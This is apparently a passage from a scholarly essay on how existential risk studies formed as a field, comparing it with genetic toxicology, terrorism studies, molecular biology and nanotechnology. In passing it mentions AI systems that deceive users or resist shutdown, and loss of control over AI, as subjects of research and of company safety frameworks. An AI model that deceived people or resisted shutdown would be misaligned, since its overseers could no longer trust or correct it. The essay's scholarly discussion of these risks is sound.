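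The 1975 Asilomar meeting offered a model of scientists governing themselves. By 1973 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg and colleagues asked others to postpone certain experiments, although nobody had yet been harmed, and all of them appear to have complied. At Asilomar about 150 molecular biologists agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment, to develop safer host organisms, and to keep deferring the riskiest work. Their recommendations formed the basis of much of the regulation that followed.

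AI developers can copy the idea of acting before a disaster and adding precautions as the danger grows. But Berg's colleagues were mostly academics, who risked little more than a delay in their research. Ord points out that AI laboratories now depend on large companies for computing power, and that these companies want products quickly. The leading developers carried on after the 2023 call for a pause. Containment is also harder for AI, because developers may discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas biologists usually know which organism they are working with.

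The organisers of the original 1975 meeting left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda and invited only one bioethicist. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, said they had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". The Future of Life Institute took a wider view at its 2017 meeting on AI. AI researchers have also governed themselves in ways that did not derive from the 1975 meeting. In 2020, for instance, the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to discuss the possible effects of their work on society.

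The comparison with Asilomar did not depend on the shared list. In 2009, eight years before the institute's meeting, a panel of the main American association of AI researchers met at the same site to discuss the long-term future of AI. People have also called for an "Asilomar moment" in nanotechnology and geoengineering.

Biologists also worry about dual-use research, which can help or harm people, and about information hazards, the harm that true information can do when it spreads. The tournament applied this caution unevenly. Its funders feared information hazards, so the organisers kept the questions about extinction from pathogens out of the main contest. Williams explains that participants answered them in separate surveys without writing down their reasons. But for AI, teams wrote summaries of how a machine might kill everyone, and the methods they named included bioweapons.

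That difference suggests that the idea fits some parts of AI better than others. A method for making a virus more contagious is dangerous in one obvious way, and nobody can recall it once it is public. The same is true of detailed instructions that a chatbot might give, and of a powerful model that anyone can download. It is much less true of research on why AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown. Hiding that research could keep it from the people most likely to find mistakes in it, and other developers may need it to make their own systems safe.

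### The categories in company safety frameworks

Leading AI developers now publish safety frameworks. In these, a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model has it. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks converge on three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and loss of control over the AI.

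A company's framework resembles the shared list but arranges the risks differently. Bostrom and Rees set AI beside engineered disease, while the framework treats engineered disease as something AI might help a person cause. It omits volcanoes and climate change, because a chatbot can do little to cause either, and includes chemical weapons and hacking, neither of which was in Bostrom's 2002 classification.

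The field has personal links to AI companies. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, including Dafoe, Avin and Beard, worked on the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind and helped introduce its framework in 2024. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled the "AI Safety Levels" in its first framework on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

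These links show that people carried ideas from the centres into the companies, but not that the centres were the only source. Governments had grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together long before anyone tested a chatbot. A company worried about regulators or its reputation would probably have chosen the same weapons, and computer security experts would have warned it about hacking. The idea of losing control of AI owes much more to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though AI safety researchers developed it largely on their own. The list's most plausible contribution is that companies treat a machine that escapes control as the same class of problem as a biological weapon and use similar thresholds for both.

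Silva and Oduro object that most frameworks have no such threshold for racial discrimination, so no level of it triggers extra safeguards. They found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. These show that a company can address both discrimination and catastrophe in one framework. Early drafts, and interviews with the people who wrote them, could show whether other companies considered including discrimination and decided against it, or started with a list of catastrophes and never thought to add it.

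### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* joined critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, says these critics want to push the subject aside or into the distant future.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint with 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

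People who read about extinction became more likely to think that AI could cause it. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

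One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which a frightening headline makes a reader care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away. It also doesn't test what happens inside institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that funding, expertise and the attention of regulators remain open questions. A minister who cares about both kinds of harm may still have only one team of officials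 to work on them.

Critics who make the institutional argument need to show cause as well as timing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction drew investment into AI, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction.

Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and one for a political communications agency, so persuading the public is part of their job. But their finding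 fits Hoes and Gilardi's result that immediate harms worry people more.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the list. To do that, researchers could show one group the 2023 statement with its comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, and show another group the statement without it. They could then ask both groups how much governments should spend on each danger, which would show whether the comparison raises concern about AI, lowers concern about the others, or does neither.

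### Effects on biology, climate and nuclear war

Once AI was on the list, researchers could also ask how it might worsen the other dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems may do this without becoming superintelligent. It proposes specific ways this could happen, as a first step towards estimating how likely they are. This idea owes much to the list, because it requires treating AI and the other dangers as parts of one problem.

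The link between AI and biological risk is now a major concern. Ord thinks language models could help more people learn to make and release dangerous pathogens, which adds to Rees's old worry about a lone fanatic. Some funders now support biosecurity mainly where it overlaps with AI, which could lead researchers to neglect measures unrelated to AI. Yet the protections Ord finds most promising, cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar germs, would work equally well against a natural virus, a laboratory accident or an attack planned with a chatbot.

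Judging climate change by its chance of ending humanity shifts attention to the worst cases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change long gave 1.5°C to 4.5°C as the likely range for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and has since narrowed it to between 2.5°C and 4°C. This is mixed news for someone planning flood defences, because mild warming is now less likely too. Ord counts it as a fall in existential risk, since most of that risk came from the top of the range. He also thinks the world's emissions are well below the worst path that scientists had considered. Climate scientists would have made both findings without the list, but anyone who ranks dangers this way will read them as reasons to work on something else.

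This way of ranking probably puts nuclear war at the greatest disadvantage. Ord rated it no higher because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with today's arsenals to cause extinction. Yet the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, which amounts to more than 30 million expected deaths. Money for preventing such a war has meanwhile collapsed. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew, and Ord says that experts had to leave for other careers. There is no sign that MacArthur's money went to AI instead. But its withdrawal made nuclear war more neglected, which by the field's own test should have moved it up the list. The largest donors to existential risk research still gave most of their new money to AI.

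## How other new fields were built, and whether this one was unusual

Rich donors, famous supporters and worries about respectability recur throughout the history of existential risk studies. Sociologists and historians have found several of these in the early years of other fields too, though critics and defenders of existential risk studies often treat them as unique to it.

### When new movements arise and succeed

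Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, borrowed ideas from research on political protest to explain how new research programmes establish themselves. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue such a programme in the face of resistance from other scholars. If nobody resists, there is no need for a movement. They offer four propositions, each of which assumes that other conditions are equal:

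1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about what they understand to be the central intellectual tendencies of the day.
2. A movement is more likely to succeed when "structural conditions provide access to key resources".
3. The greater a movement's access to places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits, the more likely it is to succeed.
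4. A movement's success depends on the work its members do to frame its ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns of people in the fields they want to influence.

According to *R5* (2023), a reader's detailed notes on the article, the key resources include jobs, prestige, and organisations such as departments and informal networks. Money and opportunities to publish are the most basic. Senior scholars are well placed to lead because their reputations can withstand the risk, but less famous members also matter because they do routine research and organise conferences. Eventually some members need secure academic posts.

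Frickel and Gross explain how ideas win acceptance, not whether they are true, so a movement could have everything on their list and still be wrong.

People in AI safety took an early interest in this theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Muehlhauser then led. He asked who might put such research to practical use, and Frickel thought the obvious users were academics who wanted to change their own fields. Frickel compared the theory to a recipe still under development, and said scientists were largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science.

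The Oxford institute's "greenhouse" for new topics worked in a similar way. According to Sandberg, the institute also founded organisations and helped direct money to those topics. He adds that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that the institute started with none of these.

### Boundary work

Scientists also have to persuade people that their work counts as science. One way they do this is by attributing selected characteristics to science, such as particular methods or values, to draw a social boundary that excludes some other intellectual activity. Gieryn (1983) called this "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*.

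Gieryn expected scientists to do boundary work in three situations. When they want to expand into territory that another profession claims, they will exaggerate the contrast with their rivals. When they want to monopolise authority and money, they will call rivals within their own subject amateurs or pseudoscientists. When they want to protect their independence, they will blame outsiders for any harm that comes from their discoveries.

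Scientists can draw the boundary of science differently depending on their opponent. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science, stressed its useful, observable facts when he argued against the Church. He stressed its abstract theory when he argued against engineers, whose steam engines had impressed the public without much help from physicists. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical.

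In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists used boundary work against George Combe, the leading phrenologist, who believed that skull shape revealed character. Edinburgh University refused him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section of his own. Physiologists later adopted some of the phrenologists' ideas about the brain without accepting Combe as a scientist.

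Boundary work also occurs between specialties within science. Machine learning researchers who dismissed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "philosophy" were placing it outside their subject. The researcher who accepted "alignment" but not "that crazy safety stuff" was drawing a boundary between two closely related topics.

### Genetic toxicology: many chemicals, one concern

*Chemical Consequences* (Frickel 2004), published a year before the article with Gross, is a history of genetic toxicology, which mainly studies how chemicals damage genes. In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered in Edinburgh that highly toxic chemicals could cause mutations. For more than two decades, geneticists used such chemicals mainly as laboratory tools to find out how genes work. In the late 1960s, a small group began to warn that pesticides, food additives, drugs and cosmetics might be causing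 mutations in millions of people, who would pass them on to their descendants. The geneticist James Crow called this a "genetic emergency".

Early in 1969 the group founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. Its main organiser was Alexander Hollaender, a biochemist who had directed the biology division at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, and knew influential people in Washington. Membership rose from 87 in June 1969 to 452 a year later. By 1976 scientists had founded eight more such societies and four journals. That year Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which included mutations in the testing requirements for new chemicals and so created demand for the field's knowledge.

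The society began with 110 shares of oil company stock that Hollaender obtained from a foundation run by friends. It then raised small sums from government agencies, private foundations, and drug and chemical companies. Hollaender thought that companies would resist regulation less if they took part from the beginning. The scientists had financial motives too. Federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, and Oak Ridge biologists needed projects that promised practical benefits.

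The society made joining easy by charging $10 a year and not requiring a degree in genetics. But its council repeatedly put off proposals to cover other kinds of chemical harm, such as birth defects, because some members feared losing the subject's "genetic thrust". The society also kept its distance from environmental groups and declined to endorse particular laboratories or tests, though several members testified before Congress. Its Japanese counterpart had more trouble staying out of politics. In 1972 a representative reported that left-wing parties were using the issue to attack the government, and that this had hampered the group's development.

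This is the closest parallel to the shared list of existential risks. Both groups put dangers with different causes together because they could lead to the same outcome, and both worried about future generations. But a geneticist could use the same experiment to test whether a pesticide or a food colouring caused mutations. Existential risk researchers have had to compare dangers using arguments and estimates, because no experiment measures the chance that an asteroid or an AI system will end humanity.

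The founders of genetic toxicology wanted to protect future generations, but the field lost much of that focus and came to protect mainly people already alive. In 1973 the biochemist Bruce Ames argued that chemicals that cause cancer also cause mutations, and companies and regulators began to use his cheap, fast test to screen chemicals for cancer risk. The geneticist Hermann Muller had complained as early as 1950 that research on mutation had become "a tail to the cancer kite". The field prospered, and in *Chemical consequences*, a review of Frickel's book, Allen (2005) called it a standard part of the testing that American regulators required for drugs. But according to Frickel, few studies had monitored people in a way that could detect the long-term genetic effects that alarmed the founders.

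### Terrorism studies: a field nobody could close

In the 1970s, a new group of experts began treating hijackings, bombings, kidnappings and hostage-taking as one problem, terrorism, and attributing them to a new kind of person, the terrorist. In *Disciplining Terror*, Stampnitzky uses a 1961 case to show how differently Americans thought about hijacking before then. That August, Leon Bearden and his sixteen-year-old son hijacked an American airliner, hoping to fly it to Cuba and sell it to Fidel Castro. Prosecutors charged them with kidnapping and transporting a stolen aircraft.

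Terrorism researchers never agreed on what they were studying. A 1988 survey found more than 100 definitions of terrorism in use among them. Brian Jenkins, who led terrorism research at the American think tank RAND, told Stampnitzky that debates about definitions were the "Bermuda Triangle" of the subject, because whole conferences had disappeared into them. Stampnitzky traces the difficulty to a moral judgement within the concept, since calling violence terrorism means calling it unacceptable. Researchers have repeatedly tried and failed to produce a neutral version of the concept. Existential risk researchers have a similar problem with humanity's "potential", though extinction is easy to define.

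Terrorism experts also failed to control who could join their field. According to Stampnitzky, self-proclaimed experts continued to appear at congressional hearings, on the evening news and at academic conferences. Sageman (2014), in *The Stagnation in Terrorism Research*, argued that the surge in funding after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had harmed the field, because laymen controlled the money and spent it on their own questions. He also thought that many of the experts on television were not scholars and often had a political agenda.

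Some later assessments were also gloomy. *The Golden Age* describes much new research but only a small shift towards more rigorous data collection and analysis. Academic critics started a rival school, Critical Terrorism Studies, partly because they thought the existing one was politically biased. The scholars who challenged Bostrom's approach to existential risk were in a similar position, but they mostly stayed in the same centres as the people they criticised and wrote papers with them.

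In *Disciplining an Unruly Field*, Stampnitzky asks why participants in terrorism studies call the field a failure when its funding, publications and number of would-be experts are booming. Stampnitzky proposes that terrorism studies sits between other fields and was never a discipline with clear boundaries, and that researchers who complain of failure are judging it by the model of an ordinary discipline and trying to reshape it to fit.

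Frickel makes a related point about "interdisciplines" such as genetic toxicology, whose members leave the boundaries open because they want help from other subjects. On this view, the lack of existential risk departments does not show that the field has failed. But open boundaries worked better in genetic toxicology than in terrorism studies, because outsiders could learn a test and get results that others could check, whereas in terrorism studies a confident manner was often enough to be taken seriously.

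### Molecular biology: how far a patron steered

The Rockefeller Foundation's funding of molecular biology is a famous case of a patron helping to create a science. In 1932 the foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician, in charge of its natural sciences programme. Weaver wanted biologists to apply the methods of physics and chemistry, and he used the name "molecular biology" in the foundation's report for 1938. By 1959 the foundation had spent about $25 million on the subject in the United States.

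Historians disagree about how much this money changed the science. In *Partners in Science* (1991), Robert Kohler described Weaver as an active manager who chose the general direction, visited laboratories and encouraged some projects over others. But Kohler also stressed that scientists had their own plans and negotiated their grants. For example, Weaver encouraged the chemist Linus Pauling to turn from minerals to biological molecules. Pauling then did the work in his own way and became a leading protein researcher.

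Lily Kay made the stronger claim in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation's leaders wanted a science that would eventually help them understand and control human behaviour, an aim with roots in eugenics. In 1934 Weaver asked whether genetics might one day make it possible to breed "superior men". According to Kay, these hopes helped determine which approaches to studying life the foundation supported, and led it to favour large, well-equipped projects such as those at the California Institute of Technology.

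Pnina Abir-Am had already questioned the foundation's importance in 1982. She argued that Weaver's programme mostly moved instruments and techniques from physics into biology, and passed over some of the more original attempts to combine the two subjects. Later events offer some support for her view. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 at a Cambridge laboratory that the British government's Medical Research Council supported, although the foundation had earlier paid for some of the X-ray research on proteins there.

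A patron can thus strongly influence methods and careers without deciding what researchers discover. The arguments over Open Philanthropy and Tallinn resemble the dispute over Weaver. Like Weaver, the donors supported people who already had ideas, helped their work grow faster than their rivals' work, and later became more active in choosing projects.

The fields may differ more in what became of their patrons' values. A biologist who found eugenics repellent could repeat an X-ray measurement and get the same result. Someone who rejects longtermism cannot check a ranking of existential risks in the same way, because the ranking may depend on how much weight one gives to future people. Research on how a pathogen spreads or why an AI model deceives its users is much closer to the biology, because people with different moral views can examine the same evidence.

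### Nanotechnology: a field that rejected its prophet

Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, which described machines he called "assemblers" that would build things molecule by molecule, and warned of their dangers. In January 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and in December 2003 Congress authorised $3.7 billion over four years. By then, "nanotechnology" mostly meant research on very small materials and devices, and chemists and physicists would have recognised much of it as their ordinary work.

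Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and campaigned for the new funding, was Drexler's most prominent opponent. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he made two objections to assemblers. The first, "fat fingers", was that controlling a chemical reaction would mean controlling many atoms at once, and there would be no room for all the manipulators this required. The second, "sticky fingers", was that atoms would bond to the manipulator and could not be released.

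*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between them in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and he cited enzymes and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, as evidence that molecular machines could build things. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He said Drexler would have to explain what would do an enzyme's job in a machine that worked without water. Drexler thought precise mechanical control could do it, but Smalley thought pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction.

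Drexler was right that his proposal did not depend on picking up atoms one by one, and Smalley was right that the existence of ribosomes does not show that a much more general machine is possible. Nobody had built an assembler, so no experiment could settle the dispute. In 2006 a committee of the American National Academies concluded that scientists could not reliably predict what such machines might achieve, and it recommended experiments.

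Smalley also objected to the warnings themselves, and ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." This was boundary work of the kind Gieryn associates with monopolising authority, because it placed Drexler, who had popularised the subject, outside serious chemistry just as large sums of money were arriving. Smalley's chemical objections could still be sincere, even though they also protected the field from fears that might have cost it money.

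The field's researchers still studied some risks, such as whether tiny particles might be poisonous, which toxicologists could measure. People concerned with the long-term future took up Drexler's larger worries. Sandberg reports that in May 2012 Drexler was at the Oxford institute, discussing with Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch how to analyse the limits of technological progress.

The case of nanotechnology weakens the argument that the shared list sheltered research on AI. Nanotechnology was on the same list, and respondents to the 2008 survey rated it at least as dangerous as AI, yet no large field grew up around the dangers of assemblers. Defenders of the list can reply that it kept Drexler's ideas under discussion after the chemists had rejected them. But something besides the list must explain why research on AI's dangers grew so much more, and the most obvious candidate is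 that engineers kept building more capable AI systems while nobody built an assembler.

High-status scientists also behaved differently in the two cases. Smalley used his standing to discredit the warnings about nanotechnology. Many AI researchers did the same to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings for years, but in 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a warning about extinction. Frickel and Gross's first proposition may therefore help explain the two outcomes, though Hinton and Bengio probably changed their minds because of progress in AI.

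### How existential risk studies compares

The table is a rough summary. "Status" means standing among the scientists or officials whom a field most needed to persuade.

| | Existential risk studies | Genetic toxicology | Terrorism studies | Molecular biology | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had status | Rees and other famous supporters, mostly from outside the subjects on the list | Hollaender and several members of the National Academy of Sciences | Analysts close to government | Weaver's grantees, including Pauling | Smalley and other leading chemists |
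| Who paid | Martin at first, later mainly Open Philanthropy and Tallinn | Government agencies, with small gifts from industry | Mainly governments, especially after 2001 | Rockefeller Foundation, later governments | Governments and companies |
| Journals, degrees and posts | No journal for the whole field, few degrees, mostly short contracts | Own journals and courses, posts in government and industry, no departments | Own journals, but no settled profession | Journals, degrees and permanent posts | Journals, degrees and permanent posts |
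| Who polices entry | Donors and the heads of centres, informally | Almost nobody at the society's door, though geneticists controlled its subject | Nobody, effectively | Departments and journals | Leading chemists and government funders |

Existential risk studies only partly fits the proposition about status. Bostrom was a young philosopher when he founded the Oxford institute in 2005. Rees had already published his own warning, but he and the other famous supporters did not organise at Cambridge until seven years later. James Martin's gift gave the Oxford institute some of the support that a senior scientist's reputation might have brought elsewhere.

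The field had plenty of money but few secure academic jobs. It also recruited in unusual places. Molecular biologists met their future colleagues in laboratories and graduate programmes, while many existential risk researchers met theirs on web forums and in student groups connected with effective altruism. These forums and groups could recruit people quickly, but they mostly reached those who already liked the movement's way of thinking.

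Researchers framed the subject differently for each audience. They wrote about moral philosophy for philosophers and presented mathematical papers to computer scientists. Peter Taylor, an associate of the Oxford institute, started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific expertise on risk into the insurance industry. By Frickel and Gross's account, this tailoring should have helped the field, and it probably did. It also let each audience accept one part of the field without accepting the whole list of risks.

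The comparison has serious weaknesses. Three of these four fields became established parts of science and the fourth is thriving financially, so we can learn little from them about why new fields fail. Historians seldom write books about groups that gave up early. The propositions are also vague enough to fit most fields' histories once the outcome is known. Frickel himself said in the interview with Muehlhauser that case studies alone cannot support general conclusions, and he called for studies that compare many movements.

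Differences in size and age also limit the comparison. Molecular biology and nanotechnology became very large and had government support, while existential risk studies is still small. A better comparison might include other small fields whose main subject nobody has observed, such as the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

### What was ordinary

Even so, much of what critics and defenders emphasise looks ordinary for a new field. All five fields needed patrons. Hollaender asked drug companies to help pay for the society's first two conferences, although its research could lead to stricter regulation of their products. Having a patron with a grand moral purpose also has a precedent, since Weaver hoped to improve humanity some seventy years before Bostrom's institute opened.

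New fields also commonly borrow prestige. Cambridge's existential risk researchers had famous advisers, and genetic toxicology had the support of the National Academy of Sciences in its first years, partly because some people belonged to both the Academy and the field. Existential risk researchers presented their interests in terms that funders would accept, as the Oak Ridge biologists had done when money for basic research dried up.

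It was also not unusual that people joined for different reasons. In genetic toxicology, some wanted to protect the public, some wanted to understand mutation, and companies wanted a cheaper test. A topic can also spread well beyond its founders' interests. Jehn and colleagues found that the literature on existential and global catastrophic risk began mainly with philosophical questions and gradually took in more specific ones, such as how to feed people after a disaster. They report that research on "degrowth", or deliberately shrinking rich economies, has also diversified over time.

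### What was rarer

It is harder to find another field whose donors and researchers agreed as much as those in existential risk research. Genetic toxicologists depended on both chemical companies and the agencies that regulated those companies. These patrons had opposing interests, so the society's leaders had to appear impartial to both, which is partly why they set rules about endorsements and information. The largest donors to existential risk research mostly shared an ethical outlook with each other and with many of the people they funded, so there was less need for such rules, and researchers had less reason to write for readers who thought the whole idea was mistaken.

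Cambridge is a partial exception, since the Templeton and Leverhulme grants came from charities outside effective altruism. The Rockefeller Foundation was also a dominant funder for a time, but its grantees could be good chemists without sharing Weaver's hopes for humanity, and they could later get government money instead. Researchers who want to study existential risk without accepting longtermism have had fewer other sources of funding.

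Even fewer fields get no feedback from the event they study. Genetic toxicologists could check a result by exposing more bacteria to the chemical. Terrorism researchers can study thousands of attacks, but they still disagree, which suggests that data alone are not enough to resolve a field's disputes. Nobody can observe human extinction and then correct an estimate of it. Existential risk researchers can study smaller disasters, near misses and past forecasts, but they have to decide how much they can learn about a pandemic that might kill everyone from one that killed less than 1% of humanity.

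AI is the clearest case of a topic outgrowing the field that took it up. In genetic toxicology, concern about cancer displaced concern about future generations, but the work stayed largely within the same scientific societies and used the same tests. AI safety, by contrast, developed its own forums, training programmes and employers, and many of its researchers have no reason to read about other risks, such as volcanic eruptions or food shortages.

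Better feedback probably made this easier. In 2008 people who worried about advanced AI had almost nothing to experiment on. Researchers can now test whether a language model deceives its users, change how its developers train it, and test it again. These experiments give engineers results that others can repeat, much as the Ames test did for geneticists, but they can't show how likely extinction is. Researchers who continued to study the whole list of risks still have to compare them with one another, and nobody has devised a similar test for that.
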